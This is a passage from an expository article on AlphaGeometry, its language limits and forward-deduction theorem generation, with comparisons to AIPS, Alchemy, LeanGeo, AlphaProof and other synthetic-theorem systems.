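The larger pool also changes the comparison with people. On IMO-AG-30, AlphaGeometry solved 25 problems, close to the average gold medallist's 25.9. On all 50 problems, it solved 27, about the same as the average bronze medallist's 27.1. AlphaGeometry2 solved 42 of the 50, slightly more than the average gold medallist's 40.9.

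### What the language still can't state

Chervonyi and colleagues list four kinds of problem that AlphaGeometry2's language still cannot express: inequalities, solid geometry, non-linear equations, and problems about a variable number of points. The six olympiad problems that AlphaGeometry2 could not attempt all involve inequalities or a variable number of points.

| Problem | Task | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
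| 2001, Problem 1 | show that the sum of two angles is less than 90° | inequality |
| 2002, Problem 6 | bound a sum over the distances between n circles | inequality, variable number of circles |
| 2003, Problem 3 | show that a certain convex hexagon has equal angles | the usual proof needs inequalities |
| 2006, Problem 1 | show that AP ≥ AI | inequality |
| 2006, Problem 6 | compare areas in a polygon with any number of sides | inequality, variable number of points |
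| 2020, Problem 6 | separate n points with a line that stays far from all of them | inequality, variable number of points |

Inequalities are hard for this generator because they often hold by accident. In a random figure, one of two segments is almost always longer, and moving a few points may reverse the order. Checking a drawing therefore helps much less with inequalities than with equalities, which are probably theorems if they hold in a random figure.

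The engine would need new rules as well, since Gaussian elimination only handles equations. Chervonyi and colleagues wrote out about four pages of rules for inequalities but didn't build them into AlphaGeometry2. Some are familiar, such as AB + BC ≥ AC, or the rule that a triangle's longer side is opposite its larger angle. Many use two functions that describe how points are arranged:

- ω(ABC) is 1 if the path from A to B to C runs clockwise, and −1 otherwise.
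- η(ABC) is 1 if B lies on the line AC between A and C, and −1 if A and C are on the same side of B.

These would also help with problems that aren't about inequalities. AlphaGeometry's version of Problem 1 of 2004 omits the condition that P lies between B and C, which can be written as η(BPC) = 1. Under another of the rules, an incentre lies inside its triangle, which would distinguish it from an excentre.

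Some inequality problems have a core of equalities that the existing method can handle. In Problem 1 of 2006, I is the incentre of triangle ABC, and P is a point inside the triangle with ∠PBA + ∠PCA = ∠PBC + ∠PCB. The goal is to prove that AP ≥ AI. Angle chasing shows that P lies on the circle through B, I and C, and that the centre M of this circle lies on the line AI beyond I. Only the last step needs an inequality. By the triangle inequality, AP + PM ≥ AM = AI + IM, and PM = IM because both are radii, so AP ≥ AI. *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* credits ByteDance's Seed-Geometry with solving this problem. Seed-Geometry presumably proved the part about the circle.

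Algebraic reasoning (AR) works only with linear equations. It handles products through logarithms and sums through positions along a line, but it can't combine the two. For example, by Ptolemy's theorem, if A, B, C and D lie in that order on a circle, then AB · CD + BC · DA = AC · BD. This equation adds two products, so AR can't express it in either form.

Li and colleagues' engine, Euclidea, partly overcomes this by keeping non-linear equations separately and substituting results from the linear ones until an equation has only one or two unknowns left. Euclidea solved 595 of 601 calculation problems in the style of the SAT, the American college entrance test. It also uses ordinary angles instead of directed ones, because calculations require distinguishing 60 degrees from 120, which directed angles can't do.

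Solid geometry would require a different engine. In the plane, AR describes a line's direction with one number and an angle as the difference between two such numbers. In space, a direction takes two numbers, and the angle between two lines is no longer a simple difference. The inscribed-angle rule, which AlphaGeometry uses constantly, also fails for points that are not in one plane. The generator could still sample figures, deduce facts and trace them back, but only after someone wrote new construction actions, rules and algebra.

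Forward deduction itself has trouble with theorems about a variable number of points, because every generated figure has a fixed number of named points. The engine might prove a statement for five points and again for six, but it has no rule, such as mathematical induction, for concluding that the statement holds for every number.

### Textbook problems and famous theorems

Trinh and colleagues also tested AlphaGeometry on the 231 JGEX problems, which include textbook exercises, regional olympiad problems and famous theorems. Some are more complex than a typical IMO problem. One is Morley's theorem: if lines divide each angle of a triangle into three equal parts, the two lines nearest each side meet at a corner of an equilateral triangle.

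The table combines their results with later ones from Li and colleagues.

| Method | Share of the 231 solved |
|---|---|
| Wu's method | 75% |
| AlphaGeometry's engine alone | 85.7% |
| The same engine with human heuristics | 92.2% |
| The same engine with points from Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93.5% |
| Euclidea with a model trained on 100,000 synthetic problems | 96.5% |
| AlphaGeometry | 98.7% |

The engine alone solves 198 of these problems, so most of them need no auxiliary point. Adding the language model solves another 30. The test therefore mainly measures deduction. It reveals little about the limits of AlphaGeometry's formal language, because that language was adapted from the one used in JGEX, and problems already written for JGEX were bound to fit it well.

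### Theorems about moving points

AlphaGeometry2 finds its locus theorems, the statements about moving points introduced earlier, by comparing sets of points. For each point X, the set P(X) contains the points that control X. Chervonyi and colleagues give two examples. If A is the midpoint of BC and D is the midpoint of AC, then P(D) = {B, C}, because B and C determine A and therefore D. If A can instead be anywhere on the line BC, then P(A) = {A, B, C}. This set includes A itself because A can move along the line while B and C stay still.

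Here is how the comparison works in a figure with two orthocentres:

| Point | How the sampler places it | Points that control it |
|---|---|---|
| B, C and D | freely | each controls only itself |
| A | anywhere on the circle through B, C and D | A, B, C, D |
| H | orthocentre of triangle ABC | A, B, C, D |
| G | orthocentre of triangle DBC | B, C, D |

The engine first derives an ordinary fact about this figure, that B, C, G and H lie on one circle. HB is perpendicular to AC, and HC is perpendicular to AB, so

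∠(HB, HC) = ∠(AC, AB).

A and D lie on a circle with B and C, so ∠(AC, AB) = ∠(DC, DB). This equals ∠(GB, GC), because G has the same relation to triangle DBC as H has to ABC. The angles at H and G are therefore equal, so B, C, G and H lie on a circle by the converse of the inscribed-angle rule.

The generator then compares the sets. If three points on a circle don't depend on something that moves the fourth, the fourth must move along a fixed circle. Here the three points are B, C and G:

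P(H) − P(B, C, G) = {A, B, C, D} − {B, C, D} = {A}.

The difference isn't empty, so A can move while B, C and G stay where they are. The four points must remain on one circle, and three of them haven't moved, so the circle hasn't moved either. The generator can now write a new theorem:

*A moves on the circle through B, C and D, and H is the orthocentre of triangle ABC. Prove that H moves on a fixed circle.*

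In AlphaGeometry2's language, the conclusion is `cyclic h * * * : a`. Each star stands for a fixed point that the statement doesn't name, and the letter after the colon is the point that moves. G isn't needed to state the theorem, so it becomes an auxiliary point in the proof. A solver has to find something like G to identify the circle.

We can check the result with the triangle from earlier sections, where A is at (5, 12), B at (0, 0), C at (14, 0) and H at (5, 3.75). If D is at (9, 12), which is on the circle through A, B and C, then G is at (9, 3.75). If A moves along the circle to (7, 12.25), H moves to (7, 4). B, C, G and both positions of H are all 8.125 from (7, −4.125).

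The same fact gives another theorem if the generator compares the sets differently. The difference P(B, C, H) − P(G) is also {A}, so when A moves, the circle through B, C and H always passes through a fixed point. The solver again has to find that point, which is G.

These theorems prove only that a moving point stays on a line or circle, while a traditional locus problem may also require proof that the point reaches every position on it.

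### Harder problems and missing techniques

The olympiad's jury chooses each year's problems from a longer shortlist, sorted by difficulty within each subject. Chervonyi and colleagues took 29 problems from the hard end of the geometry shortlists from 2002 to 2022, none of which had appeared at the olympiad, and translated them into 30 test problems. They chose only problems that AlphaGeometry2's language could express. It solved 20 and failed to find a proof for the other ten. Of the actual olympiad problems that its language could express, it had solved 42 of 44.

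*Seed-Prover* says that this selection omitted many of the hard problems. On a fuller list of 39, it reports that AlphaGeometry2 solved 19 and Seed-Geometry solved 22, though AlphaGeometry2's failures include some problems it never attempted. Success also fell steeply with difficulty on the 409 problems that Duan and colleagues collected.

AlphaGeometry2 failed to solve two of the olympiad problems it could state, Problem 6 of 2018 and Problem 6 of 2023. Chervonyi and colleagues say that these involve techniques its engine doesn't have:

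- **Inversion**, which can turn circles into lines, moves each point along its ray from a chosen centre so that the product of its old and new distances stays constant.
- **Projective geometry** studies properties that survive when a figure is projected from one plane onto another, such as three points lying on a line.
- **The radical axis** of two circles is the line of points that have the same power with respect to both. Outside the circles, this means that the tangents from the point to each circle are equally long. For three circles whose centres aren't on one line, the three radical axes meet at a point.

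The training data has the same gap, because the generator uses the same engine.

But a problem that people solve with one of these techniques may also have a proof that doesn't need it. Contestants commonly used ratios, trigonometry or inversion to solve Problem 3 of the 2014 IMO, while AlphaGeometry2 added four mirror images of existing points and finished by angle chasing. Chervonyi and colleagues expect that the two unsolved problems also have proofs without the missing techniques, though these would be longer and need more auxiliary points.

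Later results support this for the 2018 problem. Most people solve that problem, which concerns a quadrilateral ABCD, with inversion, trigonometry or complex numbers. InternGeometry, a language-model agent, placed a point T on the diagonal AC, reflected it in all four sides, and then needed only angle chasing and basic theorems. Its engine had gained Menelaus's theorem, which relates ratios along the sides of a triangle cut by a line, and the power of a point, the idea behind radical axes.

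InternGeometry also solved the 2023 problem, for a total of 44 out of 50. The six it missed are the six that AlphaGeometry2's language can't express. So the language is now the main limit for the best specialised provers on this set, although the shortlist still contains problems they can express but not prove.

### Olympiad geometry in late 2026

General-purpose language models now solve olympiad geometry in ordinary mathematical prose. In 2024, Google DeepMind still used AlphaGeometry2 for the geometry problem. A year later, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42 (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers* (2025) describes another system that solved five of the six problems that year. Its geometry proof was 490 words long, compared with 495 for a human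 solution.

In July 2026, two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote), announced perfect scores at that year's olympiad, according to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026). Only seven of the 666 human contestants got perfect scores. An investor gave the same questions to four other leading models and reported that all four scored 42 out of 42.

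These models can handle inequalities and problems about n points, so the limits of a geometry language don't apply to them. But a proof in prose needs a grader or another model to check it, whereas a specialised prover builds its proof from steps its engine has derived. Specialised provers can also be fast. Seed-Geometry solved the 2025 geometry problem two seconds after receiving a human translation. AlphaGeometry2 took 20 seconds starting from the original wording, which Google's Gemini model translated. Gemini had successfully translated 33 of the 44 problems from earlier olympiads that AlphaGeometry2's language could express. Zhang and colleagues report that TongGeometry took at most 38 minutes on each IMO problem it solved, using a computer with one consumer graphics card.

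Specialised provers still train on forward-deduced theorems, but they use them in different ways.

| System | Olympiad problems solved | What the model trains on |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry2 | 42 of 50 | the problem, the auxiliary points and the whole proof |
| Seed-Geometry | 43 of 50 | the figure and the auxiliary points, without the conclusion |
| InternGeometry | 44 of 50 | its own attempts at generated problems, after initial training on human ones |
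| Euclid-Omni | 22 of 30 | the problem and the auxiliary points |

Seed-Geometry's model proposes points without being given the conclusion to be proved. According to *Seed-Prover*, this made training and solving more manageable. During the search, the engine still checks for the conclusion after each new point.

InternGeometry differs most from the original method. It first trained on 7,000 examples based on existing problems, after which it solved 22 of the 50 olympiad problems. It then trained on about 6,000 generated problems through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes its successful actions more likely. A step earned a reward only if it worked and the whole proof succeeded. If the step added an auxiliary point, the final proof also had to use that point.

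Here forward deduction supplies problems that are known to be solvable and estimates their difficulty by the number of proof steps. The developers used this estimate to give the model harder problems as it improved, which raised its score from 22 to 44. With the same problems in no particular order, the score reached only 38. Training only on easy problems gave 29, and training only on hard ones gave 24, because the model solved too few of them to learn much.

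It is unclear whether the general-purpose models with perfect scores trained on forward-deduced geometry theorems.

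## Can the method be moved to other parts of mathematics?

The generator draws random premises, deduces what follows and traces each result back. None of these steps depends on points and lines. Trinh and colleagues argue that the same procedure could produce training data in any field of mathematics that has four ingredients:

| Ingredient | In AlphaGeometry |
|---|---|
| The field's objects and definitions, in a form a program can use | points and nine predicates |
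| A sampler that draws random premises | construction actions |
| A symbolic engine that deduces facts from the premises | DDAR |
| A traceback procedure for that engine | the search for each fact's parents |

Moving the method to another field requires definitions of the field's objects, a way to sample premises about them, a symbolic engine, and a traceback procedure for that engine. "Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations" expects engineering problems with all four. Formal combinatorics, for example, is still at an early stage, which makes it hard to define the objects and sample premises about them. Building a powerful engine and its traceback procedure takes deep knowledge of the field.

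Moving the method to other parts of mathematics could be worthwhile because proofs in many fields need an expression that the theorem's statement doesn't contain. There are infinitely many expressions to choose from, as there are with auxiliary points in geometry.

### An inequality with auxiliary quantities

To show that the framework fits algebra, Trinh and colleagues compare a geometry proof line by line with a proof of Problem 2 of the 1964 olympiad. In that problem, a, b and c are the sides of a triangle, and the task is to prove that

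a²(b + c − a) + b²(c + a − b) + c²(a + b − c) ≤ 3abc.

One way to prove it is to add three quantities:

x = (b + c − a)/2, y = (c + a − b)/2, z = (a + b − c)/2.

They are positive because any two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. They also give a = y + z, b = z + x and c = x + y. Substituting these and expanding shows that the right-hand side exceeds the left-hand side by

x(y − z)² + y(z − x)² + z(x − y)².

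None of these terms can be negative, so the inequality is true. If the sides are 3, 4 and 5, for instance, then x, y and z are 3, 2 and 1. The two sides of the inequality are 168 and 180, and the expression gives their difference, 3 + 8 + 1 = 12.

Here x, y and z correspond to auxiliary points. A generator could draw a, b and c and add x, y and z, and an engine could then derive the inequality. Traceback would show that the proof uses x, y and z but the inequality can be stated without them, so their definitions would move into the proof.

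The deduction engine is the hard part, because it would have to multiply (y − z)² by x, add two similar products and expand the result, out of endless products and sums it could form. Lean has a tool called `nlinarith` that searches for such combinations, and earlier language models learned to supply it with useful terms. But `nlinarith` works towards a given goal, so it can't list what follows from a set of premises.

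### Why plane geometry suits the method

The deduction closure of a geometric figure is finite, so AlphaGeometry's engine can compute all of it. Wei, Sun and Wang (2024) point out in *Proving Olympiad Algebraic Inequalities without Human Demonstrations* that algebra has no such limit. From a > 0, a program can derive a + 1 > 0, a + 2 > 0 and so on forever, so it has to choose which consequences to keep.

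AlphaGeometry's small language also helps. Every fact takes one of nine forms, and the olympiad problems in the test set use the same forms, so even a random fact might be the goal of such a problem. A random statement in a general language such as Lean, which can express far more, is less likely to resemble anything a mathematician would want to prove.

Testing an equality on a drawing also takes little computation. Some other fields have similar tests. For instance, substituting random numbers into two polynomials will almost always expose a false identity between them. But a statement about all whole numbers can pass many tests and still be false. For example, n² + n + 41 is prime for every n from 0 to 39, but it equals 41² when n = 40.

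Geometry also has a strong deduction engine, which solves 14 of the 30 olympiad problems without any search. This improves the training data, because with a weak engine many of the "auxiliary" points would only make up for routine deductions the engine could not make.

### Random walks through first-order logic

Researchers used forward deduction to generate training data before AlphaGeometry. *Learning to Prove from Synthetic Theorems* (2020) applied it to the axioms of several fields and found that provers trained on the resulting theorems did well on theorems written by people. But the generator produced many more easy theorems than difficult ones.

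Firoiu, Aygün and colleagues (2021), in *Training a First-Order Theorem Prover from Synthetic Data*, developed the idea further in first-order logic, a general language for statements about "all" or "some" objects. Their generator, the forward proposer, uses a rule called resolution, which combines two statements by cancelling a part that one asserts and the other denies. For example, it derives "A or C" from "A or B" and "not B, or C".

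The forward proposer generates theorems by random walk. It combines two axioms, then combines the result with another statement, and continues for 5 to 15 steps, depending on the field. Because each step must use the previous result, the derivation quickly becomes deep. The last statement becomes the theorem. Uniformly random choices tended to produce exponentially long statements, so the researchers biased the generator towards short ones.

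For each field, they varied the number of steps and the preference for shortness. They chose the settings whose theorems were hardest for E, an established prover, as long as the statements stayed reasonably short on average. They also required at least 500,000 distinct theorems in a sample of a million.

A neural prover had to find its own proof of each theorem instead of training on the generator's derivation. It then learned to recognise which statements had been useful in the successful searches. On problems from TPTP, a standard library for testing provers, the basic version without learning solved 42%, while the best trained version solved 72% without having trained on any TPTP problem.

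The trained prover also solved close to 100% of the synthetic theorems in most of the fields, so it had little left to learn from them. The generator could produce only single-clause theorems that follow from the axioms alone, without new symbols or extra hypotheses. Such theorems make up 471 of the 606 TPTP problems, but only 4 of the 30 in number theory.

AlphaGeometry's traceback later made new objects possible, and its breadth-first closure gives many theorems per figure, where a random walk gives one.

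### Learning which theorems to generate

Wang and Deng (2020), in *Learning to Prove Theorems by Learning to Generate Theorems*, took more guidance from people. They used Metamath, a formal language whose only rule of inference is to replace the variables of a known theorem with other expressions. Their generator, MetaGen, picks a known theorem, finds existing proofs of its hypotheses, and joins the proofs together.

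Suppose one proof shows that x² = 1 and x > 0 imply x = 1, and another shows that x³ > 0 implies x > 0. Joining them gives the new theorem that x² = 1 and x³ > 0 imply x = 1.

Like a geometry generator that picks statements freely, MetaGen risked producing contradictory premises. If it could substitute any expression for a variable, the hypothesis A = B might become 1 = 2, and any conclusion would follow. Wang and Deng therefore accepted a new hypothesis only if the same expression already occurred in an existing proof. AlphaGeometry's construction actions avoid contradictory premises without needing existing proofs.

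They tested three ways of training the same prover, on 2,720 theorems that it had not trained on:

| Training data | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| 21,786 human proofs | 557 |
| The same, plus 10 million theorems from random choices | 565 |
| The same, plus 10 million theorems from a generator trained on human proofs | 600 |

Ten million random theorems helped the prover find eight more proofs, while the same number of theorems closer to human mathematics helped it find 43 more. Random theorems were much more useful when the prover had no human proofs. In that case, 300,000 of them raised its score from 219 to 346, and theorems from the best trained generator raised it to 357. Even these generators started from theorem statements written by people.

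Wang and Deng also explain why they didn't extend their experiments to proof assistants such as HOL Light, Coq and Isabelle. Users of these programs prove theorems with tactics, commands that break a goal into smaller goals. A forward generator needs the reverse of each tactic, which the programs didn't provide.

### Algebraic inequalities

AIPS, the system that Wei and colleagues built for algebraic inequalities, is the closest of these projects to AlphaGeometry. Its generator starts from thousands of random expressions that stay the same when a becomes b, b becomes c and c becomes a, such as

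√(a² + 2bc) + √(b² + 2ca) + √(c² + 2ab).

The engine then applies six well-known inequalities wherever they fit. One is that the average of non-negative numbers is at least their geometric mean, so x + y + z ≥ 3∛(xyz).

To use this inside a larger expression, the engine has to know whether the whole grows or shrinks when one part grows. Take xyz/(x + y + z), where all the variables are positive. Replacing the denominator with the smaller quantity 3∛(xyz) makes the fraction larger, so

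xyz/(x + y + z) ≤ (xyz)^(2/3)/3.

The engine also rearranges inequalities and links them, deriving A ≤ C from A ≤ B and B ≤ C. Since this process would never end by itself, the program selects a limited number of inequalities by length to keep after each round, and stops after at most 25 rounds.

It also discards every inequality whose two sides can't be equal. Here is why that helps. The inequality between the two means gives a + (b + c) ≥ 2√(a(b + c)), with equality only if a = b + c. Adding the three versions of this gives

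3(a + b + c) ≥ 2√(a(b + c)) + 2√(b(c + a)) + 2√(c(a + b)).

This inequality is true, but equality would require a = b + c, b = c + a and c = a + b, which is impossible for positive numbers. The left-hand side is always larger than the right, so the statement is weaker than it could be. Olympiad inequalities usually have no such slack, and many become equalities when a = b = c.

In eight hours on 32 processors, the generator produced 191,643 inequalities, or one for every 5 seconds of processor time.

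### Judging the difficulty of an inequality

Proof length is a poor guide to difficulty for inequalities. Wei and colleagues found that long chains of deductions can lead to trivial inequalities, and that hard olympiad inequalities typically take only two or three applications of a known theorem to prove.

AIPS therefore also uses tree depth, which measures how deeply the operations in an inequality are nested. A neural network first learns to predict this depth. The program then takes 1,200 generated inequalities with at least four deduction steps, sorts them from shallow to deep, and tries to prove them in that order. After each success, it adjusts the network to favour the expressions that led to the proof over those that did not.

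The researchers tested AIPS on 20 inequalities in three or four variables from the IMO, its shortlists and national olympiads. Each method had 90 minutes per problem on one processor core.

| How the engine chose its next step | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Every option in turn | 4 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 5 |
| Suggestions from GPT-4 Turbo | 6 |
| Smallest tree depth | 7 |
| Network trained only to predict tree depth | 7 |
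| Network trained further on generated inequalities | 10 |

The further training added three solved problems, but this is weak evidence that the training helped. If AIPS solved all seven problems that tree depth solved, a gap this one-sided would still appear one time in four between two equally good methods.

The generator produced some good problems. Two gold medallists and a silver medallist from China's national olympiad rated ten of its inequalities whose proofs had more than five steps, and judged some harder than inequalities from early IMOs. A major city's 2024 olympiad used one of the generated theorems.

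AIPS didn't carry over AlphaGeometry's method for auxiliary constructions. Its network ranks the expressions the engine has produced and never proposes a new quantity, such as x in the 1964 problem. Wei and colleagues also left a substitution method out of the engine because they considered it brute force. The experiment therefore supports using forward deduction to generate theorems in algebra, but it doesn't test whether traceback can teach a model which quantities to add.

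### Rewriting theorems in Lean

Lean covers many fields, so a generator that worked in Lean could remove the need to build a new language for each one. In *Alchemy*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) started from 110,657 theorems in Lean's library, Mathlib, and changed one part of each at a time.

One Mathlib theorem says that if a and b have no common factor, no prime power divides both. Another says that a and b have no common factor if some multiple of a leaves remainder 1 when divided by b. The program can replace the assumption of the first theorem with that of the second:

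*If ac leaves remainder 1 when divided by b, then no prime power divides both a and b.*

In some variants, the new proof derives the original assumption in one step and then follows the original proof. Other variants replace an expression with an equal one. Lean checked all the variants and accepted 6,326,649 of them. Finding the theorems that could be combined took about 1.7 million core-hours.

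Wu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter language model with and without the variants:

| Test | Without variants | With variants |
|---|---|---|
| Mathlib theorems, random selection | 58.22% | 59.82% |
| Mathlib theorems whose proofs use a theorem not seen in training | 38.52% | 43.22% |
| miniF2F, a set of competition problems | 34.01% | 36.48% |

The gain of 4.70 percentage points in the second row amounts to 78 more theorems. On miniF2F, the model solved 89 problems instead of 83.

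These gains are modest for a corpus 57 times as large as Mathlib, perhaps because the variants repeat so much. The researchers also extracted individual proof steps for fine-tuning, but after removing repeats they had only about 30,000 new ones for each of the two kinds of change. Adding more steps of the same kind soon stopped helping. The researchers suggest that further progress depends on using more kinds of deduction.

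The added proof step has been compared to constructing an auxiliary point, but the comparison is loose because the step adds no new object and only recovers an assumption from the original theorem.

### A language model as the generator

*LeanGeo* replaced forward deduction with a language model. Its developers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro five random theorems from their geometry library and asked it to invent a new theorem with a proof. They repeated this 5,000 times with different selections. Lean accepted the wording of 89% of the statements, but only 14% of the attempts, or about 700, also had a proof that passed the check.

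The developers used these theorems for initial training and used the valid statements without a working proof as exercises for reinforcement learning. Training raised the model's success rate on 122 geometry problems, with one attempt at each, from 2.52% to 10.92% (about 3 problems to about 13). Some of that gain may come from familiarity with Gemini's style, because Gemini had also generated 20 of the test problems.

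A language model can imitate the theorems that people find worth stating, but most of its proofs fail. A forward generator produces a derivation with every theorem, even if the theorem interests no one.

Lean also didn't check every step itself here. The library passes routine steps to an outside program, and the developers had not yet managed to turn that program's answers into proofs that Lean can verify.

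Working in Lean removes some limits of a geometry language. The developers used trigonometry from Mathlib to prove Problem 1 of the 2001 IMO, an inequality between angles that AlphaGeometry2's language can't express.

### AlphaProof and translated problems

Google DeepMind used a different method for the rest of olympiad mathematics. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, which was trained on problems that people had written. A language model translated about 1 million of them into Lean, often in several versions, producing about 80 million formal statements.

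Many translations were inaccurate, but this did little harm because AlphaProof tries to prove or disprove each statement, so even false ones are useful for training.

AlphaProof's network suggests tactics, and a tree search tries them in Lean. When the search succeeds, the network learns from the result. Before this main stage of training, the network had trained on code, mathematical text and about 300,000 proof steps written by people. The main stage took the equivalent of 4,000 of Google's AI chips running for 20 days.

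AlphaProof also has to invent auxiliary objects. Hubert and colleagues give the example of introducing the smallest prime factor of n! + 1 to prove that there is always a prime larger than n. AlphaGeometry's model learns such steps from finished figures, but AlphaProof has to learn them from human proofs or find them by search.

The systems differ in where they get a statement and where they get its proof:

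| System | Source of the statement | Source of the proof |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry | random figure | the engine's deductions |
| Forward proposer | random walk from axioms | search by the trained prover |
| MetaGen | combination of existing theorems | the joined proofs |
| AIPS | random expression | the engine's deductions |
| Alchemy | one change to a Mathlib theorem | the old proof plus one step |
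| LeanGeo's generator | language model | the same model, checked by Lean |
| AlphaProof | translated human problem | search by the trained prover |

At the 2024 olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry. AlphaGeometry2 handled the geometry problem because Mathlib lacked much of what olympiad geometry requires. Together, the two systems scored as many points as a silver medallist, though AlphaProof needed days of computing.

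For very hard problems, AlphaProof generates its own exercises. A language model writes simpler, more general or otherwise related versions of the problem, and AlphaProof trains on them before returning to the original. This raised its success rate on past IMO problems by 15 percentage points over a long search alone. It isn't forward deduction, because the variants come without proofs and stay close to the original problem.

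The major mathematical results of 2026 came from general-purpose models, and it is unclear whether their training included theorems made by forward deduction.

### Weak engines or uninteresting theorems?

Forward deduction has achieved less in other fields than in geometry, possibly because those fields lack a good enough deduction engine, or because random deduction in them produces theorems that are of little use for training a model.

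In *AI for Mathematics*, a review of the field, Ju and Dong (2026) write that systems like AlphaGeometry usually depend on an engine made for one field and may need substantial changes to work in another. AIPS is an example, since its developers had to write the theorems and the rules for matching them by hand, which they describe as slow work and a limitation.

Firoiu and colleagues are more concerned about whether the theorems are worthwhile. They selected theirs for difficulty, variety and short statements, but a worthless theorem can meet all three conditions. For example, a program can multiply two huge primes and ask for the factors of the product. The question is short, extremely hard and different for every pair of primes, but we learn nothing about the rest of mathematics from the answer. Firoiu and colleagues suggest judging a theorem by how useful it is in proving others.

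Wernhard (2026), in *Generating Theorems by Generating Proof Structures (Extended Version)*, tested a similar idea in propositional logic, the logic of "not" and "if … then". Starting from three axioms and one rule, two long runs produced about 52 million proofs. They proved 544 of the 1,374 theorems in a collection taken from Metamath's library. The runs missed 60% of these human theorems and produced tens of thousands of other results for each one they found.

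Wernhard then looked for steps that many proofs share. If a piece of proof takes 10 steps and occurs in 50 places, storing it once as a lemma saves 49 × 10 = 490 steps. Ranking the pieces by this saving picked out theorems that people had also thought worth recording. In one list, half of the top 64 were in the human collection. Adding such lemmas as starting points, along with a few more runs of the original kind, raised the total from 544 to 697.

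The lemmas also helped existing provers, but the benefit depended on the selection. Vampire, one of the strongest provers for first-order logic, solved 1,023 of the 1,374 problems without them, 1,290 with a list of 100, and only 1,064 with a list of 12,000. The long list raised the total for leanCoP, a much simpler prover, from 90 problems to 609. A large stock of minor facts apparently helps a stronger prover less.

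Wang and Deng's experiment also suggests that the choice of theorems matters, since the trained generator improved the same prover over five times as much as random choices did. But that prover already had all the human proofs. Without them, random theorems provided most of the improvement, so even undirected deduction can provide basic training.

AlphaGeometry's data is evidence that uninteresting theorems alone don't explain why the method is hard to move to other parts of mathematics. When Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the same engine to write school exercises in *Towards Generating Controllable and Solvable Geometry Problem by Leveraging Symbolic Deduction Engine*, they had to add a filter. It kept only problems that used all their premises, covered the required theorems, had the shortest possible solution and matched the intended difficulty. With the filter, two of the human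 ratings for readability rose from about 3.5 to about 4.5 out of 5. AlphaGeometry's model learned from theorems without any such quality filter.

AlphaGeometry could probably learn from theorems nobody would care about because its deduction engine is strong. The engine handles routine deductions, so a theorem that still needs an added point contains a step worth learning. The human-chosen construction actions also help. Alchemy has no comparable way to separate routine steps from inventive ones, and AIPS instead checks whether equality is possible. In a new field without a good engine, it would therefore also be harder to identify which generated theorems are worth training on.
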